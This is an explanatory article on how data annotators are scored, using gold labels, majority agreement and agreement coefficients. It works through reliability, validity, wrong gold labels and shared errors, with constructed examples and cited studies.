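# How Data Annotators Are Scored: Gold Labels, Majority Agreement and the Tests of Validity and Reliability

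## How annotators are scored and what a good score would show

Data annotation is the work of adding labels, ratings or other information to raw data so that developers can train or test an AI system on it. Annotators might outline the pedestrians in a street photograph, pick the better of two chatbot answers or write a caption for a video. Some are experts in a field such as law or medicine, some are crowdworkers who take small paid jobs on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and some work in annotation centres that serve AI developers. An item is anything an annotator labels, such as a comment, an image or a pair of answers.

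Most of the examples that follow use the same task. An annotator reads comments from a social media site and marks each one as harmful or not harmful, following written instructions. The client is a company that pays for the labels to train an automatic filter, and it wants to know which annotators to trust.

The client cannot look up which annotators are right, because a team that already had the true answer for every item would not need annotation (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, *Data Annotation as Measurement*, 2026). Managers therefore use proxy scores, which stand in for a quality they cannot observe directly. A high proxy score may reflect accuracy, meaning how often the annotator gives the correct label where one exists. It may also reflect conformity, meaning how closely the annotator's labels follow other people's, right or wrong.

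### The scores in use

The most direct method is to compare an annotator's answers with gold labels, which experts or the client fix in advance and treat as correct. A manager mixes items with gold labels into the ordinary work, and the score is the share of them the annotator gets right. *MultiProSE* (2025), an Arabic dataset for detecting propaganda, mixed 100 such texts into each round and discarded all the labels of anyone who scored below 70 percent. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) describes a dataset of tweets with one gold tweet in every group of five. The dataset excluded a worker's labels for the whole group if they got the gold tweet wrong, and all their labels if they scored below 70 percent overall. The gold tweets were ones with perfect agreement among their labels, so this score also depended indirectly on agreement.

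Agreement with the majority can be measured without an answer key. An annotator's score is the share of items on which they chose the majority label, meaning the label most annotators gave to that item. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018) cites a study that classed workers as cheaters if they disagreed with the majority more than 67 percent of the time.

Raw agreement can flatter people, because two annotators will agree on many items by luck. Agreement coefficients correct for this. The best known, Cohen's kappa, is

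κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of items on which two annotators agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* has an illustration that carries over to comments. Two people each roll a die and mark a comment harmful whenever a six comes up. They agree on 72 percent of comments without reading any, and their kappa is zero. If they read the comments, used "harmful" just as often and agreed on 90 percent, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or about 0.64. Kappa is only one of at least 22 published coefficients, by a count that Harvey and colleagues cite, and nobody has settled which to use or what value is good enough.

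Three other scores don't require expert labels or majority agreement. An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it will pass, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. Self-consistency is how often an annotator gives the same label when shown an item again. Approval history is the share of a worker's past jobs that clients accepted. Teams often combine several scores. For the offensive-tweet task in *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), each batch of 40 questions included one attention check, two repeated tweets and two tweets that the researchers had already labelled. They dropped every batch in which the annotator failed two or more of these five checks, which removed 12 percent of the data.

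Daniel and colleagues list how clients on crowdsourcing platforms use these scores: they filter out labels, reject work, bar workers from later tasks, or give a trusted worker's answers more weight when combining several people's labels. *Conceptualizing Precision Labor in Artificial Intelligence Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports on fieldwork in China, including nine weeks that the first author spent working in an annotation centre. Clients typically demanded overall accuracy above 95 percent. One worker at the centre, who had been both annotator and reviewer, said that "accuracy means meeting clients' requirements." Managers enforced the accuracy target with pay deductions, suspensions and compulsory unpaid retraining.

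Clients still have an obvious reason to score annotators. Some annotators click at random, and a client who pays strangers for thousands of labels needs some way to detect this.

### Four qualities in one number

A single score can mix at least four qualities: accuracy, conformity, care (the attention an annotator gives to each item) and expertise (the knowledge the task calls for). In a constructed example that separates them, ten comments need labels. Seven are plain enough that any attentive reader will label them correctly. The other three use coded phrases that sound innocent but are abusive to those who know the code. Most of the annotators don't know it, so the majority label is right on the seven plain comments and wrong on the three coded ones.

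| Annotator (constructed) | Correct labels | Matches with majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: careful, does not know the code | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Ben: careful, knows the code | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Carla: careful, knows the code, but enters what she expects others to enter | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Dev: knows the code, but skims and slips on three plain comments | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Majority agreement puts Ana and Carla at the top and Ben, the only annotator with no mistakes, behind them. It does detect Dev's carelessness, so it is useful in a crowd where carelessness is the main problem. Scoring against a full set of correct gold labels would put Ben first but give the other three the same score of 7. Those scores would not show that Ana needs to learn the code, Dev needs to slow down, and Carla needs a reason to enter the labels she believes are correct.

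The choice of gold items matters as much. If the client tests only on the seven plain comments, Ana, Ben and Carla all score 7 out of 7, and Dev scores 4. That score measures care and very little else. Such a choice is common enough to worry about. The researchers in *CrowdWorkSheets*, for example, deliberately picked test tweets on which they expected no disagreement. This is a sensible way to avoid punishing people over debatable items, but it doesn't measure how they handle the hard ones. Attention checks are even narrower. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) notes that workers can easily tell them from the real questions and pass them while doing the real task badly.

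### Reliability and validity

Testing researchers have long distinguished reliability from validity. Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of its construct, the quality it is meant to measure.

Annotation involves two measurements that are easily confused. One is the label an annotator gives a comment, and the other is the score a manager gives the annotator. Much of the literature is about whether the labels are reliable and valid, but the same questions apply to the annotators' scores.

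The four annotators show how a score can be reliable but invalid. Suppose they label ten new comments a week later, again seven plain and three coded, and get the same majority-agreement scores as before: 10, 7, 10 and 4. The scores are repeatable, but as a measure of accuracy they still rank Ben below two people who missed every coded comment. A longer test of the same kind would only make that wrong ranking more stable. The same scores are fine as a measure of conformity. Unofficial Google Data Science gives the example of using a bathroom scale to measure height, where weighing people repeatedly gives steadier readings but still doesn't measure height.

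A score still has to be reliable, because one that changes erratically from week to week cannot measure accuracy or anything else. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, treat reliability as necessary for validity but not sufficient. They also give the best defence of agreement measures, which is that teams cannot measure validity directly and so have to use something they can compute.

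Evidence for validity comes in several kinds. A measure has content validity if it covers the whole of its construct; a gold set of plain insults leaves out coded abuse. A score has convergent validity if it correlates with other sound measures of the same or a related quality, for instance if annotators with high gold scores also do well when an independent expert reviews their other labels. It has discriminant validity if it is unrelated to things it should not measure. If annotators who speak a minority dialect scored lower than equally accurate colleagues, the score would reflect dialect as well as accuracy. A score has predictive validity if it predicts something that matters, such as an annotator's error rate on next month's comments.

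### Why teams seek agreement they do not trust

To learn how annotation teams deal with this in practice, Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications from 1972 to 2026 and, late in 2025, interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects, nine of them also as managers. All ten held research roles and lived in North America, so the interviews are good evidence of how researchers reason but a poor guide to working life in a commercial annotation centre.

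Eight of the ten managers checked a sample of labels by hand to see whether it passed what they called the "sniff test". Seven calculated agreement between annotators, and four compared labels with gold labels. Four volunteered that high agreement does not imply correct labels. Most managers still sought high agreement because they felt outsiders would not accept the data without it. One participant described a gap between what is publishable and what researchers ought to be doing. Agreement is also easy to compute, since it requires only two labels per item.

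Trying to raise agreement can change what a team measures. One participant had labelled court transcripts for gender stereotypes, such as remarks that sexualise a woman. Her team decided to label longer stretches of text, partly because annotators would then agree more often. This increased reliability but reduced content validity. A remark made three times in one exchange now counted once, although, as she pointed out, repetition affects how listeners take it.

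### Five sources of annotation problems

Harvey and colleagues distinguish five possible causes when a label does not match the gold label or the majority, and the annotator is only one of them. The table gives their definitions and remedies, but its examples are constructed.

| Source | What is wrong | Example | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator did not follow the instructions | A tired annotator skims past an open threat | Retrain, give feedback, filter annotators |
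| Ambiguity | The instructions do not settle the answer | No rule covers mock insults between friends | Improve the instructions, refine the labels |
| Impossibility | The item does not hold enough information | "You know what happens next", with the rest of the thread missing | Re-process the data, filter items |
| Subjectivity | The answer depends on values or beliefs | A crude joke about religion | Improve the instructions, refine the labels |
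| Identity | The annotator is not from the population the team wanted | A chatbot's labels, where the team wanted human reactions | Filter annotators |

Ambiguity and subjectivity are defined differently, but the recommended remedy for both is clearer rules, which suit ambiguity better. A clearer rule can tell annotators how to label mock insults, but for the religious joke it can only favor one opinion over another. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research from seven venues between 2020 and 2025, object more broadly to treating disagreement as technical noise.

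Retraining or removing annotators helps only with error and identity. But an annotator's agreement score can fall for any of the first four reasons in the table, and a team can't tell which from the score alone. Identity problems may not lower the score at all, since a chatbot can match the majority very well. To tell the causes apart, Harvey and colleagues suggest asking the same people to label the same items again, which helps distinguish ambiguity from subjectivity, and adding a "cannot tell" option, which reveals impossible items.

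*The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws on nine months of fieldwork in China. According to Harvey and colleagues' account of the study, managers tended to treat all low-agreement labels as errors, and they rejected the work of large numbers of annotators without paying for it. When the instructions or the data were at fault, this punished annotators for a problem they had not caused and left the problem in place.

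### What published research reports

Papers leave out so much that it is hard to know how often researchers check their annotators. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) made the largest count so far for language research. They used the AI model Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published at the main computational linguistics venues between 2018 and 2025. On a hand-labelled test set, the model matched the agreed human answers 79.9 percent of the time, about as often as two human readers matched each other.

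Papers gave the source of the annotators for 90.4 percent of tasks and their expertise for 86.5 percent. They mentioned annotator training for only 18.7 percent and released usable guidelines for 34.1 percent. For 1,605 tasks, about 60 percent, they named no agreement measure, sometimes because one person had done all the labelling.

The share of tasks with any reported filtering after collection fell from 28.1 percent in 2018–2021 to 23.9 percent in 2022–2025. This may reflect a decline in crowdsourcing, where filtering is most common, rather than laxer practice. Crowdsourcing fell from 46.7 to 25.0 percent of tasks over the same period. The share of tasks with no stated way of resolving disagreements hardly changed, from 77.4 to 75.6 percent.

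These are rates of reporting, and a team may well have filtered its data without saying so. The filtering figure is also less reliable than most, because two people who read the same papers to decide whether any filtering had taken place had a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.19. But other counts support the same conclusion. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), which covers human evaluation of long machine-written texts, found filtering steps such as attention checks in 6 percent of papers and some procedure to ensure annotation quality in 22 percent.

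Very few researchers report using scores to weight labels. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found weighted voting in five tasks and some form of filtering in 669. In their collection of papers introducing text datasets, Klie and colleagues found that most teams settled disagreements by majority vote and only three datasets came with a statistical model for combining the labels.

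## Scoring annotators against gold labels

An annotator's match rate on a gold test is the share of hidden gold items for which they chose the gold label. The client compares this rate with a cut-off to decide whether to keep, retrain or remove the annotator.

*Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) describes a typical version, run through CrowdFlower, a company that passed small online jobs to workers. The workers judged whether the products in a retailer's search results matched what the shopper had typed. They had to pass a set of 20 training items before doing any paid work. After that, they saw five gold items for every 20 ordinary ones. Anyone who missed a gold item saw the correct answer and the reason for it, and workers whose match rate fell too low were warned and then blocked.

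The number of gold items and the passing score vary widely. The *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) put two gold recordings into each set of tasks. *SemStyle* (2018), a project on image captions, required annotators to score 70 percent. *See What LLMs Cannot Answer* (2024) required at least 90 percent on a test before the real work began.

### How much of the score is luck

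Suppose an annotator labels 85 percent of all comments correctly. Their match rate on a random sample of n gold items will vary around 85 percent, with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true accuracy. With 20 items this is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 20), or about 8 points, so a score of 77 or 93 would be nothing unusual.

The table gives the chance that annotators of different true accuracy pass a test of 20 gold items, assuming that the gold labels are correct and the items are equally hard.

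| True accuracy | Passes a 70 percent cut-off | Passes a 90 percent cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | under 1% |
| 70% | 61% | 4% |
| 80% | 91% | 21% |
| 85% | 98% | 40% |
| 90% | over 99% | 68% |
| 95% | over 99% | 92% |

The lower cut-off rarely removes a good annotator, but it lets through a quarter of those whose true accuracy is only 60 percent. The higher cut-off fails about a third of people whose true accuracy is exactly 90 percent. Comparing two annotators is harder still, because someone with a true accuracy of 80 percent will equal or beat someone with 90 percent on about a quarter of such tests.

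This problem is worse with very short tests. In the tweet dataset with one gold tweet in every group of five, a worker who labeled 85 percent of the gold tweets correctly would lose 15 percent of their groups, however accurate the other four labels in each group were.

Reliability puts a number on this for a whole group of annotators. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in accuracy:

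reliability = σ² / (σ² + (μ(1 − μ) − σ²) / n)

Here μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of annotators' true accuracies. If μ is 0.85 and σ is 0.05, a test of 20 gold items has a reliability of 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.00625), or about 0.29. Luck accounts for the other 71 percent of the variation in scores. Reaching a reliability of 0.80 takes 200 items.

That figure depends heavily on how much the annotators differ. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) simulated 31 workers whose accuracies ranged from almost always wrong to almost always right, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. For such a crowd, the formula gives a reliability of about 0.70 with ten items. A short gold test can therefore identify people who click at random in an open crowd, but it is a poor way to rank a trained team whose members are all fairly good.

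### How many control questions are enough

Gold items also take up time that annotators could spend on new comments. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best split for tasks with numerical answers, such as estimating prices. In their simplest model, worker j's answer to item i is

x_ij = t_i + b_j + noise

where t_i is the true value and b_j is the worker's bias, such as a habit of guessing low. Each worker answers ℓ items, of which k are control items, another name for gold items. The client estimates each worker's bias from the control items, subtracts it from the worker's other answers and averages the corrected answers. The expected squared error is then

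(v / r)(1 + 1/k)

where v is the variance of the noise and r is the number of workers who answer each ordinary item.

Adding control items makes 1/k smaller, which improves the estimate of each worker's bias, but it also makes r smaller, because fewer answers are left for the ordinary items. The best number of control items is close to √ℓ. For a worker who answers 100 items, the exact best number is nine. By the same formula, using one control item or 50 would make the error about two-thirds larger, while using 20 would make it less than 8 percent larger. If workers differ in noise as well as bias, the best number rises to roughly √(3ℓ).

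A client needs fewer control items if it estimates the biases from all the answers together, including those to ordinary items. The optimum is then about the number of answers per worker divided by the square root of the number of ordinary items. With 100 answers per worker and 2,500 ordinary items, the optimum is two control items. This works only if the statistical model is right. When the researchers simulated biased workers but fitted a model that ignored bias, the best number of control items rose to almost half of each worker's answers, and even then the results were worse than the simpler method's.

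*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) repeats the square root as a general rule of thumb. But Liu, Steyvers and Ihler derived it for numerical answers, and it minimises the error in the combined answers rather than in the ranking of workers. For an annotator who labels 400 comments, the rule gives 20 gold items, which in the earlier example meant a reliability of 0.29. That may be enough for combining labels, because averaging over several people cancels much of the luck in their scores, but it is not enough for deciding whom to dismiss. The rule would give 200 gold items only for an annotator who labels 40,000 comments.

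### When the gold label is wrong

So far the gold labels have been correct. Suppose instead that a share e of them is wrong, that there are only two possible labels, and that the annotator's mistakes have nothing to do with the mistakes in the gold. An annotator with accuracy a matches the gold by being right where it is right or wrong where it is wrong:

match rate = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 10 percent of the gold labels are wrong, a perfect annotator scores 90 percent and one who is 80 percent accurate scores 74 percent. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, but the better annotator still scores higher on average. Wrong gold labels mainly harm reliability. If each annotator gets a fresh random sample of gold items, the reliability of the 20-item test above falls from 0.29 to 0.16, and reaching 0.80 takes 425 items instead of 200.

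Errors that annotators share with the gold labels do more damage. An annotator who repeats every mistake in the gold labels, and makes no others, scores 100 percent with a true accuracy of 90 percent. An annotator who makes no mistakes still scores 90 percent. A client using a 95 percent cut-off, like the one clients set at the Chinese annotation centre, would keep the first annotator and reject the second.

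The four constructed annotators from the previous section show how this could happen. If the client's expert does not know the code either, the three coded comments get the wrong gold labels. The gold scores then measure conformity to one expert, and they are the same as the majority-agreement scores, with 10 out of 10 for Ana and Carla, 7 for Ben and 4 for Dev.

There is good evidence that AI models can learn to match wrong labels. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited a set of 400,000 scanned documents that researchers use to train and test software that sorts documents into 16 types. Seven student volunteers checked every document over about two years and found that 10.5 percent of the labels were wrong, including 5.2 percent where no category fitted and 3.8 percent where a different category was correct. Yet the best published model matches the original labels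 98.8 percent of the time, so it must be reproducing most of the wrong ones.

Some of that may be memorization, because 35 percent of the test documents have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data. But the models also learned mistaken conventions. The test set contains 54 copies of a placeholder page for images not available online, most of them labelled "advertisement". All 45 models that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified every copy as an advertisement, including the 11 copies that the dataset labelled as something else. Annotators who get feedback whenever they miss a gold item could learn a wrong convention in the same way, though this experiment tested only software.

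Wrong gold labels can also hide how good the best performers are. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic, and found about 42 percent of the translations wrong in each. They then scored three AI models against the original and corrected translations. On FOLIO, the corrections raised the score of the strongest model, Gemma 4, from 50.9 to 74.2 percent and GPT-4o-mini's from 48.4 to 61.5 percent, which widened Gemma's lead from 2.5 to 12.7 points.

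### How often gold labels are wrong

These audits cover answer keys used to score AI models, just as gold labels are used to score annotators. A client who picks 100 straightforward comments by hand can expect fewer errors, but labels from experts or long-established datasets can still be wrong.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, and found that about 12 percent of the original labels were incorrect. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions on which developers test their strongest AI models. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) could confirm only 668 of them as written, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The fault in a revised question could be in its wording or worked solution rather than its answer. A separate review, *The Answer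 Is Not the Argument* (2026), examined 99 of the exam's physics questions and found 16 reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

*Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025), the closest case to the harmful comments, audits three sets of tweets and reports error rates of 23.3 percent for sentiment, 31.7 percent for stance (whether the writer is for or against something) and 48.7 percent for hate speech. The auditors applied their own guidelines, so some of these errors may be disagreements about definitions. For instance, people can disagree about whether a slur that a group uses about itself is hate speech, and a single gold label cannot represent both views.

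Auditors disagree about which labels are wrong, even for photographs. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared two independent relabellings of ImageNet. One found 11.1 percent of the original labels wrong and the other 15.7 percent. They agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86 percent of images.

Managers of gold sets often have to decide what to do with an item that everyone misses. The item may be hard, or its gold label may be wrong. For the paper's main result, Guo ran 66 image classifiers on ImageNet and found 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict from the relabellers, 61 percent had a wrong label, compared with 28 percent among images that a single ordinary classifier got wrong. People may not fail in the same pattern as classifiers, but a manager should at least check the gold label before blaming the annotators.

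### Who checks the gold

In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) reviewed how researchers check labels and other measurements made by AI models. They searched 2,143 papers from eight leading journals and found 27 that used a model in this way. Of these, 22 compared the model's output with gold labels or other reference measurements, and 16 used references that came from people. Five papers did not report how much their human coders agreed, and others reported only low or moderate agreement.

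Some of the gold sets were also very small. One study had human labels for 50 of its 68,000 posts. With a sample of 50, an accuracy of 85 percent would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and a rare category might not appear at all. Seven papers took their reference labels from existing software, such as programs that count emotional words, and five of them had not checked that the software worked for their task.

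The problem extends beyond social science and AI-made labels. Sheshadri and Lease (2013) collected crowd-labelled datasets in *SQUARE* to compare ways of combining labels, and noted that not all studies report agreement for their gold labels.

Even high agreement would not prove the gold labels correct. Borin (2022), in *All that glitters*, points out that annotators could all be following a clear but false manual. Borin also checked who the "experts" were in a 2008 study that compared them with crowdworkers. The source papers for the expert labels described some of these experts as trained linguists, but others only as "human annotators" or undergraduates.

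Desai and colleagues recommend writing a formal codebook, training the people who make the gold labels, having several of them label each item, correcting their agreement for chance and discussing the disagreements. The discussion matters most for an annotator like Ben, because it lets the one person who knows the code explain it.

### Which items become gold

Accurate gold labels can still give a misleading score if the gold items differ from the ordinary work, and clients have practical reasons to prefer easy items. *SemStyle* used "clear exemplars", revised or removed questions that workers kept getting wrong, and added questions on which three annotators agreed. CrowdFlower's documentation suggested this method. It removes faulty items, but it also removes hard ones and makes the score depend partly on agreement, as with the gold tweets chosen for perfect agreement.

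Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, defend easy items as a way to check whether annotators are making an effort. In one of their models of annotators choosing the better of two AI answers, a committed annotator chooses as a thoughtful person would, and an uncommitted one chooses at random. If thoughtful people prefer the first answer 55 percent of the time, then on ten such items a committed annotator would match the gold label about 5.5 times and an uncommitted one five times, so the client could barely tell them apart. If thoughtful people prefer it 98 percent of the time, the expected scores are 9.8 and five.

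They therefore recommend gold questions with near-certain answers and the same format as the ordinary questions. In their experiments on Prolific, an online platform for recruiting study participants, such questions were better than standard attention checks at revealing how annotators were behaving. This supports using easy gold questions to test whether annotators are careful, but not whether they have expertise.

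The mix of labels in the gold set also affects annotators' scores. In a constructed example, 5 percent of all comments are harmful, but the client makes half of the gold items harmful to test both labels equally. Eva recognises 60 percent of harmful comments and 98 percent of harmless ones, while Finn recognises 95 percent of harmful comments and 85 percent of harmless ones. Finn scores 90 percent on the gold set and Eva scores 79, but on the ordinary comments Eva is right 96 percent of the time and Finn only 86.

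Both rankings are valid, since Finn is the better choice if the client most needs to catch abuse, and Eva if the client wants the fewest errors overall. A representative gold set of 20 items would include only one harmful comment on average, which is too few to measure how well an annotator catches abuse. The client learns more from separate match rates for harmful and harmless comments.

If annotators get feedback on gold items, the mix of correct labels among those items can also change how they label everything else. Le and colleagues tested this by splitting 255 workers among five versions of the search task, which differed only in their training items. "Not Matching" was the correct label for 8 to 84 percent of the training items, depending on the version, and for about 83 percent of the items used to test the workers.

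Individual workers were more accurate when the training mix was closer to the real one. Their average accuracy rose from 69 percent in the version with the fewest "Not Matching" training items to 79 percent in the version with the most. This is weak evidence for using representative training items, because someone who answered "Not Matching" every time would have scored 83 percent. In the version with the most "Not Matching" items, the same person would also have got 84 percent of the training items right, enough to pass a 70 percent cut-off without reading any of them.

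Majority labels were most accurate when workers had trained on the most balanced set, with 87.7 percent correct compared with 85 percent for the most lopsided set. The researchers concluded that workers had learned to expect the common label and so missed the exceptions. The exact differences are uncertain because only 17 to 37 people passed each version of the training, and the share of "Off Topic" items also changed between versions.

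Annotators can come to recognise gold items that a client reuses, so a gold set needs regular replacement as well as checking.

### The case for gold labels

Despite these faults, the gold-match rate is the only common score that compares an annotator's labels with something outside the annotator pool. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler had 155 students estimate the prices of 80 household products, and every student tended to guess too low. Comparing the students with each other could not have revealed this, because in the model above, adding $10 to every true price and subtracting $10 from every worker's bias leaves all the answers the same. A few known prices can show whether the products are cheap or the students are guessing low.

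Gold scores can also improve the final labels. Le and colleagues cite a film classification test in which weighting workers by their error rates on gold items raised accuracy from 95 to 99.8 percent. Annotators can dispute a gold label because it is a definite claim about a particular item, and some workers on the *SemStyle* task did so successfully.

In some fields gold labels can be close to perfect. As a control, Brunello and colleagues reviewed 213 logic translations that instructors had validated with an automatic checking tool, and found no errors.

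Even fallible gold labels may be more accurate than the majority answer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audited multiple-choice tests of cybersecurity knowledge for AI models. It selected questions on which at least half of the models gave the same answer and that answer differed from the gold label, then had GPT-5.4 check 998 of them against authoritative sources. A majority vote would have overruled the gold label on all of these questions, but GPT-5.4 found the gold label correct in 65.4 percent of cases, wrong in 25.4 percent and uncertain in the rest.

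## Scoring annotators by agreement with the majority

Many projects have no gold labels, because making them takes expert time. *Calculating Worker Agreement with Aggregate (Wawa)*, a help page from Appen, which sells annotation services, describes agreement with the annotators' combined answer as a common way to score annotators on such projects.

Platforms can act on these scores without anyone looking at the work. Amazon's *HIT Review Policies*, which documents an older version of Mechanical Turk, describes settings that automatically approve or reject a worker's submission based on their agreement score. Toloka, another crowdsourcing platform, gives sample code that, once a person has given at least ten responses, rejects all of them if they differ significantly from the majority. Ten responses are too few for a precise score. If someone matches the majority on 80 percent of items in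 the long run, their score on ten items has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

### When agreement tracks accuracy

The formula for faulty gold labels also works when the reference is another annotator or a majority label. With two possible labels and unrelated mistakes, an annotator who labels a share q of comments correctly agrees with a reference that is right on a share a at this rate:

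match rate = qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)

Each extra point of annotator accuracy changes the match rate by 2a − 1 points, where a is the proportion of items the reference gets right. If the reference is right 60 percent of the time, annotators who are 70 and 90 percent accurate score 54 and 58, and a client would need many items to tell them apart. If the reference is right 50 percent of the time, everyone scores 50, and below that the better annotator gets the lower score.

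In *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019) extended this result to groups. They scored each person by their average rate of agreement with the other members. Of any two people, the more accurate one has the higher expected score as long as the rest of the group is right more than half the time on average. They checked this against four datasets in which the truth was known independently, for instance because doctors had followed up the patients.

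| Task | People | Items | Rank correlation between agreement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Diagnosing skin lesions | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Forecasting political events | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Picking the larger of two cities | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

These are strong correlations for a score that needs no answer key. The good performers resembled each other, but the poor ones went wrong in different ways and so did not resemble even other poor performers. About 20 to 30 decisions per person were enough to pick out a group that was clearly better than average, although that is easier than ranking individuals.

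The derivation assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the true label is known, one person's mistakes don't help predict another's. Kurvers and colleagues relaxed this assumption in simulations where people's decisions followed those of an "opinion leader". The correlation weakened but almost always stayed positive, as long as average accuracy was above one half. But the simulations spread the dependence evenly over people and items, and the researchers point out that the result can fail if the dependence is concentrated in certain people or items.

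### Counting an annotator's own vote

Kurvers and colleagues compared each person only with the others. Many agreement scores include the annotator's own vote in the majority, which inflates everyone's score.

If an annotator works with two peers who are each 70 percent accurate, and all three make their mistakes independently, the peers disagree with each other on 42 percent of items. On those items the annotator's own vote decides the majority, so the annotator always matches it. The table compares agreement with this majority to agreement with one randomly chosen peer and with a group of ten such peers.

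| Annotator | One random peer | Majority of three, own vote included | Majority of eleven, own vote included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 71% | 55% |
| 70 percent accurate | 58% | 79% | 71% |
| Always right | 70% | 91% | 95% |

In groups of three, counting an annotator's own vote in the majority raises everybody's score by 21 points compared with scoring against a single peer. This doesn't change the order of annotators who have the same peers, but it makes cut-offs misleading. An annotator who flips a coin would pass a 70 percent cut-off more often than not on a long test. Scores from groups of different sizes aren't comparable either, since the coin-flipper in a group of three gets the same 71 percent as a typical annotator in a group of eleven.

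The example in Amazon's documentation has the same problem. Three workers answer four questions, but one question doesn't count toward the score because the software treats their answers, "Furry", "fur" and "furr", as three different answers. Worker 1 matches the majority on the other three and scores 100 percent. But the other two workers disagreed on two of those questions, so Worker 1's own answers created the majority. Worker 1 would score 67 percent if measured against a random co-worker instead.

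The remedy is to compare each annotator with the majority of the others and skip ties. If the two other annotators are each 70 percent accurate, the coin-flipper then scores 50 percent, the typical annotator 64 percent and the perfect annotator 84 percent.

Dropping items without a majority also creates a problem, because those items are often the hard ones. Toloka's *Majority vote* describes a task where people choose at least three of twenty categories for an image, or report that the image did not load. People rarely choose exactly the same categories, so the score mostly depends on images that everyone reported as not displayed. Those reports may be correct, or they may come from people clicking through in a hurry.

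### When most annotators make the same mistake

When annotators share errors, the best annotator can score lower than the typical one. In a constructed example, 80 percent of comments are plain, and each annotator labels 90 percent of these correctly. The other 20 percent use the code that most people don't know, and each annotator mislabels 80 percent of them. With a large crowd, the majority label is right on nearly all plain comments and wrong on nearly all coded ones.

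A typical annotator's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76 percent. Their agreement with the majority is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 88 percent. A perfect annotator's agreement with the majority is only 80 percent, because they match it only on the plain comments.

The match-rate formula ranks the annotators wrongly for all the comments together. The majority is right on 80 percent of them, and because this is well above one half, the formula gives the better annotator the higher score. With a = 0.8 it gives 66 percent for the typical annotator and 80 percent for the perfect one. The perfect annotator does score 80 percent, but the typical annotator scores 88 percent, because they make the same mistakes as the majority. The formula does hold within each type of comment, where accuracy raises the score on plain comments and lowers it on coded ones.

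With the same error rates, the perfect annotator ranks below the typical one once more than a ninth of the comments are coded.

Kurvers and colleagues found a similar split in their data. People who agreed more with others were more accurate on the cases most people got right, but not on those most people got wrong. The high correlations in their table therefore show that agreement can help identify people who are good at the common cases, which most people get right. The score probably won't help a client find someone like Ben, who knows the code.

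### A test with known ages

In *Validity, Agreement, Consensuality and Annotated Data Quality*, Baledent, Mathet and colleagues (2022) asked students to guess the ages of people in 100 photographs, a task they chose because it calls for interpretation but has an indisputable answer. The true ages ranged from three months to 97 years. They analysed the 42 students who answered every question. These students tended to guess too high for young people and too low for old ones, so the group's average was often wrong in a predictable direction.

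An annotator's error was the root-mean-square distance between their guesses and the true ages. For agreement, the researchers measured how widely a group's guesses for each photograph varied, averaged this over the photographs and called it the group's disagreement. They then defined

consensuality = disagreement without the annotator − disagreement with the annotator

A positive value means that the group agrees less when the annotator leaves.

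The students' ranks on consensuality and accuracy were not strongly correlated, although the five or six least accurate students were also nearly the least consensual. Among the better students, consensuality was a poor indicator of accuracy.

This affects how far a manager can go in removing outliers. When the researchers ranked the students once and removed them in order, starting with those who agreed least with the consensus, the most accurate student was about the tenth to go. Recalculating the ranking after each removal worked better, because the first 15 or so students removed were mainly poor performers and the most accurate student lasted until about the 25th removal. The average error of the remaining students fell at first, then rose slightly after the 16th removal.

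Agreement looks like a much weaker guide to accuracy here than it did for doctors and forecasters. One possible reason is the students' shared bias, since a student who guesses an old person's age correctly is further from the group than one who guesses too low like everyone else. This is also a single experiment with students in their twenties, and the researchers do not expect the exact pattern to carry over to other tasks. They recommend that managers establish the true answers for part of the data and use that part to check whether agreement goes with accuracy before relying on agreement for the rest.

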